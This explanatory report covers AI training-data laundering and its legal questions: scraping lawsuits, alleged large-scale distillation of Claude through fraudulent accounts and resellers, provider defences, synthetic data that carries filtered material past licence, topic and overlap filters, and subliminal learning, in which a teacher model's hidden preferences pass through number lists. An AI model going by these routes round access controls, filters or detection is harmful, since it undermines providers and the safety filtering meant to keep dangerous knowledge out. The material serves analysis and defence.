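Google sued SerpApi in California over the same system and has lost twice. SerpApi disguises its automated searches as those of ordinary users, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that such methods count as circumvention and that Google had the right to sue. The problem with Google's case was the material that the system protected.

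Section 1201 protects technology that controls access to copyrighted works with the copyright owner's authority. On 20 July 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers permanently dismissed Google's claim over ordinary search results because SearchGuard did not control access to a copyrighted work. She let Google amend its claim over material it licenses from others, such as pictures in the information boxes beside the results. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the content's owners.

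In August, Google filed an amended complaint with details of its licensing terms, according to *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026). Google relied on its agreements with Reddit and two unnamed partners, and on its own privacy policy. On 9 November, Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four as evidence of the owners' permission. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again; otherwise the case would end for good.

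In July, Engelmayer distinguished Google's case on the ground that Google had said little more than that it had licences, whereas Reddit had described specific restrictions and duties to protect the content. Google then described its Reddit licence and lost again, so better drafting can't fully explain the different outcomes. Reddit could show that users had given it permission in the user agreement and that it had given Google permission in the licence. Engelmayer also required less of Reddit, since he held that owners need only have authorised protective measures in general. The judges also differed on search snippets, some of which Engelmayer thought original enough for copyright. An appeal court may eventually have to choose between their approaches.

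The Google rulings weaken the case of model providers who hope to use the DMCA against people who harvest outputs. If nobody owns copyright in a model's answers, even a strong technical barrier around the service doesn't protect the kind of work that Section 1201 covers.

### From a research dataset to a commercial model

Sometimes the intermediary has a legal privilege that the final user lacks. In September 2022 the technology writer Andy Baio used "data laundering" to mean an arrangement in which universities or non-profits collect copyrighted material for research and companies then build products on the result. One of his examples was the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled billions of image links and captions, and researchers at a Munich university helped develop the model. Stability AI, which had supplied computing power, then sold access to the model.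 Baio also cited Make-A-Video, which Meta trained partly on about ten million clips that Oxford researchers had gathered from the stock-footage company Shutterstock.

This route can leave the source visible. LAION published its links, so photographers could check whether their pictures were on the list. The more serious problem is divided responsibility, because the researchers can say they sold nothing and the company can say it collected nothing.

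European copyright law gives researchers more freedom to copy works for automated analysis than it gives companies, which must respect an owner's opt-out. In *Kneschke v. LAION* (2024), a photographer sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures to check it against its caption. The Hamburg Regional Court held that the research exception covered the download, even though companies could also use LAION's free dataset of image links. The ruling excused only LAION's copy, so a company that downloads the pictures from those links needs its own exception or licence for the new copies it makes.

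A "research only" licence on the dataset adds little, because the researchers usually don't own the works inside it. They can license their own selection and captions, but the photographer's copyright binds a company that never accepted the researchers' terms.

In the United States, the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* similarly distinguished training on books from pirating them. Some of the pirated copies came from Books3, a collection that an independent developer had assembled and a research group had included in a public training dataset. It made no difference that others had gathered the books first. Mukherjee and Chang recount that when the parties settled, the judge asked why the agreement did not require Anthropic to delete what it had downloaded from Books3.

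*Bartz* is a single trial court's ruling, but its reasoning makes it risky for a company to download a dataset by relying on someone else's research privilege. The ruling is less useful against a company that takes over a finished model, or trains a new one on that model's outputs, because such a company may never copy a book.

### A rule that would follow the model

Mukherjee and Chang want to close this gap with a rule adapted from American criminal procedure. If the police find a key in an illegal search and use it to open a locker, a court will usually exclude what was in the locker as well as the key. Lawyers call such evidence "fruit of the poisonous tree". Under the proposal, a model whose training infringed copyright would be the tree, and later models that depend on it would be the fruit. The burden of proof would fall as follows:

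1. The copyright owner must have a court ruling that the first model's training infringed copyright and that no defence excused it.
2. The owner must then make an initial showing that the later model is "principally derived" from the first, for instance because its developer started from the first model's weights, distilled it, or took a material share of the training data from its outputs.
3. The law would then presume that the later model is tainted, and its developer would have to prove otherwise on the balance of probabilities.

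The last step departs from the usual federal rule, under which a party facing a presumption only has to produce some evidence against it. Mukherjee and Chang would make the developer persuade the court, and they cite patent law as a precedent. When a patent covers a manufacturing process that outsiders can't observe, a US court can require the accused manufacturer to prove that it used a different process.

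A developer could escape in two ways. It could show a clean lineage, with licences, lists of every training dataset and a record of which model each version started from. Or it could show that it had removed the taint, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by using unlearning, with the result verified by independent auditors. Rewording the first model's outputs would not count. Mukherjee and Chang would accept membership-inference tests only as supporting evidence, because of the tests' error rates.

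If the developer fails, the court could order it to disable the affected part of the model, pay a royalty, or withdraw the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. The court would order destruction only in exceptional cases.

A model is tainted if it depends materially on any tainted predecessor, however many generations back the taint began. The rule sets no numerical threshold for material dependence. Suppose the first model in a chain is tainted, and each later developer takes 60% of its training data from the model before and the rest from clean sources. If 60% is enough for dependence, every model in the chain is tainted, although by the fifth step only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the data traces back to the first model. A developer who takes 8% directly from the first model might escape the presumption. Share of data is a crude measure of influence, but a rule that treats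 these two developers so differently needs a better definition of "principally derived".

Mukherjee and Chang respond to the objection that their rule would chill innovation. They argue that it would push developers towards lawful data, as the fall of the file-sharing service Napster helped make room for licensed music streaming. They also note that damages can be lower for innocent infringers and that courts can limit an order to one component of a model.

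This doesn't fully address the problem of an innocent downstream developer. The main reason for shifting the burden is that developers hold the records of how they trained their models. But a small company that downloads an open-weight model and adapts it has no records of how the original was trained, so it can't prove a clean lineage. It probably can't afford to retrain from scratch either, and lower damages would help little if it had to withdraw its only product. A fairer version might put the burden on whoever trained the base model, and protect later users who made reasonable checks before they had notice of a judgment.

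Another objection is that Mukherjee and Chang's rule would extend copyright beyond its usual limits, allowing a lawsuit over a tainted model even when nobody can find protected expression in its outputs. They reply that the rule covers only the means of training and gives nobody ownership of facts or style. But a model may have learned only facts from its predecessor, as a student can learn chemistry from a pirated textbook, and liability for an infringing copy has generally not extended to a later product that contains none of the author's expression. Mukherjee and Chang concede that copyright law currently has no such doctrine. Mark Lemley, co-author of the *Mirage* article, warned in 2017 that a strict version of such a doctrine could penalise valuable products that do not themselves infringe.

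Mukherjee and Chang would treat a model as a poisonous tree if its training relied on pirated books, but the judge in *Bartz* considered the piracy separately from the training. If the piracy did not taint the first model, as his reasoning implies, it is hard to see why it should taint a later one.

The proposal might also reach few of the people it targets. Developers often settle before a final judgment, as Anthropic did, which leaves no infringement ruling for the proposal to rely on. Even with a judgment, Mukherjee and Chang accept that it binds only the developer who lost and those closely connected to it, so an unrelated downstream developer could dispute the original infringement again. The copyright owner must also show that the two models are connected before any burden shifts, and laundering hides that connection.

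The proposal would not help the provider whose answers A posted and B used. It depends on an earlier copyright infringement, and a breach of terms is not one, even if B's model derives entirely from the provider's.

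## Distillation from models whose terms forbid it

Courts offer a model provider little help against a third party who trains on its outputs. Providers therefore try to prevent distillation by controlling who can use a model and what those users see. How well this works depends partly on how much a student model can learn from the teacher model's text alone.

### What a student can learn from text

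At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose a sentence begins "The doctor picked up the", and the teacher's scores are 5 for "phone", 3 for "chart" and 1 for "violin". If those were the only options, their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Someone who reads only the finished sentence will probably see "phone", but the probabilities also show that "chart" was reasonable and "violin" was unlikely.

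Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Trained networks often put nearly all the probability on one option, so they divided the scores by a temperature τ greater than 1 to even the probabilities out. For an option *k* with score *s*<sub>k</sub>, *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the formula as

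$$p_k(\tau) = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities in the example to about 67%, 24% and 9%. The student's scores go through the same formula, and the loss measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = \tau^2 \sum_k p_k^{\text{teacher}}(\tau)\,\log\frac{p_k^{\text{teacher}}(\tau)}{p_k^{\text{student}}(\tau)}.$$

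The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Hinton and colleagues used cross-entropy, which differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. The factor τ² compensates for the loss's gradients, which shrink roughly as 1/τ² as the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues also found it helpful to add a small ordinary loss on the correct answers.

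Distillation from sampled text is simpler. The developer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student on them with the ordinary next-token loss. With unlimited samples, this would push the student towards the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1. But a developer usually collects only one or a few answers to each question, too few to reliably include a word like "violin", which would appear in about one in 63 continuations of that sentence.

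Most commercial models are available only through a chat window or an API, which lets programs send requests and receive replies. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that soft-target distillation is impossible through an API because it doesn't expose the necessary information. Some providers have shown customers the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but these are a small part of the full set. Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probabilities of all tokens.

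Sampled text can still teach a student model a lot, such as how to break a problem into steps or when to use a tool. Lambert thinks it helps most when a developer moves into an unfamiliar field. His example in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* is a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. The developer could collect a frontier model's answers to similar problems and use them for an initial round of training.

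Text from a teacher is much less useful in reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. It tries tasks, and training strengthens whatever succeeded, such as code that passed its tests. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) describes distilled text as a "cold start" that gets the student to the point where some attempts succeed. Lambert reports that researchers have seen students get worse with certain teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one available.

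Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that the student model may not learn the teacher's safeguards. This seems likely if the developer collects mostly successful answers and few refusals.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this kind of training.

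| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and harmless-sounding answers to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, and vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
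| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product roadmap |

MiniMax generated about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%, but DeepSeek's requests were unusual. In some, it asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and those grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. In others, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

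Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. All of this evidence comes from access records, not from examining the student models, so it can show who asked the questions but less about how they used the answers. The evidence on MiniMax shows the most because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

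Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, but published descriptions of the evidence rather than the logs. It also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* favours stronger protection for American models but cautions that the counts are allegations nobody has independently verified.

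The 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. A programmer using a coding tool could easily reach that total, so a limit on each account would have to be very strict to catch these accounts. Usage varied widely between accounts, since Moonshot used only "hundreds" of them. Even if it had 999, each would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges, but a business that has built a product on Claude could legitimately send far more.

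In a later case, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. It made the accusation in a letter to two US senators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Over those 45 days, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A limit of 20 a day per account would have interrupted many ordinary customers, and the operators could still have collected just as much by using 32,000 accounts.

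### Resellers

Anthropic says the companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and spread requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Chinese developers call these resellers "transfer stations". Most of their customers are probably not training models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the people who buy access through them because American companies don't serve China. The resellers charge up to 70 to 90% less than the official price.

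Resellers can afford such prices partly because they exploit free credits and share subscriptions among customers. Some also record their customers' questions and Claude's answers and sell the logs as training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, which draws on an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Such a reseller acts as an intermediary twice, first by hiding the customer from Anthropic and then by supplying Claude's answers to a developer who may never have contacted Anthropic.

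Qian also found that some resellers charge for Claude but secretly send requests to a cheaper model. A developer who buys their logs can't be sure that Claude wrote the answers, so hiding the source can harm the buyer as well as the provider.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made much broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies described transfer stations, cloud providers and services that combine many models as ways to reach American models and hide who was asking.

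Their strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows only that the companies wanted the data. Measuring how much the companies depended on it would require comparing their models with versions trained without it.

The dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek had also published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

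DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions under the V3 name throughout 2025, and the agencies may have combined several campaigns under one heading. If so, the error would be in the dates, not in the accusation itself. But a reader still can't tell which American model supposedly helped train which DeepSeek version. This matters because the agencies call V3's reported $5.6 million training cost misleading for leaving out the cost of distilled data.

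The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so training on its answers isn't obviously a breach. The agencies would have made a stronger case by separating permitted use from use that broke a provider's terms.

### Replies from China

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry had not addressed any of the allegations about particular companies or the account of how they routed requests.

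China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July, the ministry had similarly argued that both countries commonly use distillation, while denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

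The ministry is right that American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, a US start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude's answers. The dispute is about permission, so both sides' use of the same technique doesn't settle it.

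One of the most specific accusations concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Rumours then spread that the model was a product of distillation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied this on 21 July, saying that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture (Li Yutong, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, 2026). A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

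Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia's starting date is wrong. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* shows that Fable 5 was already available before the US government restricted it on about 12 June. Customers regained access in early July. Anyone who had collected answers before the restriction had at least a month to use them before K3 came out.

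A month is still short for training a large model, though a developer can add data near the end. Lambert thinks Fable 5, as a teacher model, probably had no effect on K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers complained that the White House had offered no evidence.

### How much distillation explains

Using Anthropic's figures, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. For comparison, Olmo 3 was trained on 20 billion tokens in the stage where a model imitates example answers. Lambert concluded that the collected data could meaningfully improve a model at this stage. On the same assumption about exchange length, the Alibaba campaign would have produced about 290 to 720 billion tokens.

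He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter much and thought they were probably a small team's experiment. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so they could greatly understate the total. They also don't measure quality. Developers usually discard many answers, and some of the exchanges may have served only to clean up existing data.

The main argument against treating distillation as the core of Chinese development is that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's performance. Beren notes that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any reasoning examples to start from. That version was less polished and less efficient to train, but it showed that a developer could train a reasoning model without a teacher model. Beren works at Zyphra, which also trains on other models' outputs, so he has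 some interest in defending the practice. But his argument rests on published experiments, and Lambert reaches a similar view.

According to Li Yutong, Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised the release of K3's weights but conceded that distillation alone could not explain the model's performance. His concession is useful evidence because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. However, *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* describes the model as "somewhat distilled" and says it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

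Distillation also saves money and computing power. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, and a company that pays for a teacher's answers is in effect renting the provider's chips. Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Beren says the alternative, paying human experts to write out solutions, is slow and expensive. But China has plenty of such experts, so losing access to the models would raise costs more than it would stop progress. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent start-ups more than large companies with their own data.

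The evidence supports a weaker claim than the agencies made. Distillation probably helped several Chinese companies add particular skills to their models sooner and more cheaply, especially coding and tool use, but the evidence doesn't show that the models would have been much worse without it. A developer could test this by training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, but outsiders don't have the data to do so.

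### What each defence can observe

Through identity checks, a provider can learn who opened an account, but not who is sending requests through it or where the answers go. Uren reports that resellers get past even live biometric checks, sometimes by using other people's identities. Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudulent users most often exploited the routes open to those groups. The extra checks fall on people who may have the least time or paperwork for them.

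A provider can learn more about the purpose of a request from usage patterns than from the request alone. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless by itself. Its purpose becomes much clearer if tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To see this, the provider has to compare accounts, and resellers make that harder by mixing in other customers' requests.

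A researcher running a benchmark, or a business processing thousands of invoices, can also send long series of similar requests. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's ten million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the other accounts would flag 22,500 distiller accounts and almost 50,000 innocent ones. A flag might therefore justify a closer look, but hardly an automatic ban. Users in China already complain of suspensions without warning, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Many are evading a regional restriction, but that doesn't mean they are training a model.

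**Hidden reasoning** means withholding from all users the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers, so the provider doesn't need to identify anyone. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation. Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of defences that change what users receive, and most did little harm to the student model trained on the outputs. Removing the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its ability to write code.

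Finished code may contain most of what the student model needs, while a bare numerical answer to a mathematical problem teaches it very little. That difference matters because coding was a main target of the campaigns Anthropic described. Distillers also try to recover hidden reasoning by asking the model to reconstruct it, as DeepSeek did. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users from using it to check how the model reached its answer.

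**Altering outputs** is meant to make answers less useful for training while keeping them readable. In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, the computer scientist Zico Kolter described choosing the teacher model's words so that the resulting text trains student models poorly. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it has to optimise against a stand-in, and a defence that works against one student may fail against another.

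The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would limit the damage to fewer users, but it makes every mistake in detection more serious. A wrongly flagged customer may build faulty software with the worse answers, without knowing to complain as they would if they were suspended. The agencies also say that Chinese companies already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

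**Sharing information between providers** can expose a campaign that spreads its requests over several services. Anthropic shares technical signs of suspicious activity with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and the agencies want services that combine several models to take part as well. If the same payment details or infrastructure appear at three companies, they may together recognise a campaign that none of them could detect alone. But a customer whom one provider wrongly suspects could also lose access to several.

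None of these measures penalizes a company much if it gets caught. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* therefore proposes trade restrictions followed by financial sanctions, including against the resellers. A government wouldn't need to detect every account to deter a company that fears losing access to chips or American investors. But it would need convincing evidence of who was responsible, and Uren doubts that Washington would risk its wider relationship with China over distillation.

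A provider could also withdraw its model from sale and use it only in its own products. Temporary US export controls on Fable and another Anthropic model, Mythos, had a similar effect in June 2026. Uren thinks the controls would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

### Buying conversations that already exist

Even good detection can miss distillation when the conversations were legitimate. Suppose a software company spends a year using a model to repair its own code and then sells the saved conversations to an AI developer. The customer was real, paid full price and asked ordinary questions. The sale happens outside the provider's systems, so the provider can't detect it through identity checks or usage patterns. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation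 attacks*, calls the purchase of such conversations "an elusive vector".

These logs may be better training data than their origin suggests. Lambert says that finding good questions is now often harder than getting answers, and logs of real customers' use contain both. But the buyer can't choose the questions, and the logs may contain trade secrets or personal details that create new legal problems.

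The provider can forbid customers to sell their conversations, but that ban doesn't bind the buyer. The sold conversations still lack the model's reasoning, because the provider hides it from everyone. Altering outputs would help only if the provider changed every customer's answers. A watermark in those answers might leave traces in a model trained on them.

Developers can also train on the answers of an openly published model that itself learned from a restricted one. If Kimi K2.5 learned partly from Claude, Thinking Machines may have passed some of Claude's abilities on to Inkling by training it on Kimi's answers. Thinking Machines would not have needed an Anthropic account to do this, and Anthropic would have had no requests to inspect.

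## Synthetic data and the filters it can pass through

A developer can filter a model's training data to keep out restricted material. But another model may have already learned from the documents the filter removes. If the developer then adds text that the other model wrote, some of the excluded material can come back.

### Filtering by licence, topic and overlap

A licence filter checks the label on a file or website and keeps the text only if the label permits the intended use. It enforces a source-based rule and depends on the labels being right. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) points out that databases of copyrighted works are incomplete and split between countries. It is also hard for software to tell an original from a copy that somebody else has put online.

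A topic filter enforces a content-based rule. It reads the text itself and removes, for example, anything about making pathogens more dangerous.

An overlap filter keeps benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) out of the training data, since a model that has seen the questions will score too well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents an open model family, reports a search of its data for any run of eight tokens that also appeared in a test item, with more weight given to rare phrases. The search found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. The paper acknowledges that the filter can't find paraphrased or translated test items, so the true rate could be higher.

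### How excluded material comes back

Developers make synthetic data in two main ways. They can give a model a document and ask for a new version, such as a textbook page turned into questions and answers. Or they can give it only a short instruction, such as a request for algebra problems with solutions, and let it write from what it has learned.

When a model rewrites existing texts, the developer can filter the originals first and record which one each new text came from. Text that a model writes from its own knowledge has no single original, because it draws on the model's whole training corpus, which the developer usually can't inspect.

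Suppose a publisher refuses to license a chemistry handbook for training.

1. The developer removes the handbook from its corpus.
2. It asks a commercial model for 50,000 questions and answers about chemistry. That model trained on a corpus that included the handbook.
3. Some of the answers restate the handbook's explanations in new words.
4. The developer runs its filters on the answers. The licence filter finds only the commercial model's terms, and the overlap filter finds no long run of matching words.
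5. The new model trains on the answers and learns part of what the handbook taught.

The developer can truthfully say that the handbook was never in its corpus. As with the student's pirated textbook, whether this is laundering depends on whether the rule covers facts as well as wording. If the developer had excluded the handbook for its dangerous content, a topic filter could still catch that content in the fourth step.

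*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a small model trained on synthetic physics problems and tested partly on problems the researchers had adapted from public documents. The frontier model that wrote the training problems might have memorised those documents, so their content could have reached the small model through the synthetic data. The paper calls this route "indirect contamination".

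### Removing a topic before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well topic filtering works against knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. It used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related biology, as a safer stand-in for that knowledge.

Their filter had two stages. The first was a list of key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents containing at least two of the terms went on to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. Over 90% of the corpus never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list flagged, about 8.4% of the main corpus.

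O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on either filtered or unfiltered data. Multiple-choice scores can be misleading, because someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% on WMDP-Bio. So they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and in a second version had the models assess each answer without seeing the others. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in other subjects did not measurably drop.

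The filtered models were also hard to retrain. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within several hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the missing topic, and they still knew much less than the unfiltered model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts how a finished model processes dangerous text.

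This barrier is modest in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can do that could train for longer. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, because WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That argument is weaker if an unfiltered model can write such text cheaply.

In one failed experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the documents with false information, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to retrain than an ignorant one. Instead, training on the rewrites often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents helped the models guess by exposing them to biological vocabulary, rather than teaching them true facts. Still, a developer who removes documents on a topic and then adds rewritten versions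 of them should test the model again.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered well when they could read the abstract. A model with a search engine could therefore look up what it had never learned, although its user could do the same. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, which is a reason to combine it with filtering. None of the defences worked when the researchers retrained a model and also gave it the abstract.

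O'Brien and colleagues think filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. Other researchers have had less success using filtering against general tendencies such as toxicity.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A tendency can spread through training data that doesn't mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining replies, without seeing the instruction, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

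van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. A student based on the model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher with that preference. A student that trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers named him in about 0.06%. But the effect was uneven. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and Ministral, a European model, hardly changed at all.

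The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate those numbers by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also represents a love of cats in the student. In a different model, that direction may represent something else. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference.

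Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base model. They compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased one.

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
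| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The percentages cover many training settings. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

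Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one case, a student model named the wolf in about 50% of answers with its standard opening instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues found transfer even when they trained all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Both findings may be right, and a developer can't rely on either.

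Subliminal learning is a good reason to record which model wrote a dataset, because reading the dataset reveals little about the traits it can pass on. A reader can't tell from any single list of numbers that the teacher model loves cats. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. A developer that knows which model wrote the numbers can test that model for unwanted traits or choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's.

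This argument has limits. Recording the teacher's name doesn't help if nobody has noticed the teacher's bias, and inspecting the data can sometimes help. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and in Pythia this preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer. A developer with clean data from the same model might notice such a difference in frequencies. These experiments also transferred simple preferences, which is very different from transferring the contents of a book.

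### Benchmark questions as a test case

Benchmarks allow a cleaner measurement because researchers know exactly which questions are off limits and can tell from the score whether those questions influenced the model.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks until an overlap filter no longer detected them. They then trained 13-billion-parameter models on the reworded questions and tested the models on the originals.

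| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded questions | After training on the test itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8 | 85.9 | 100 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7 | 95.3 | 100 |
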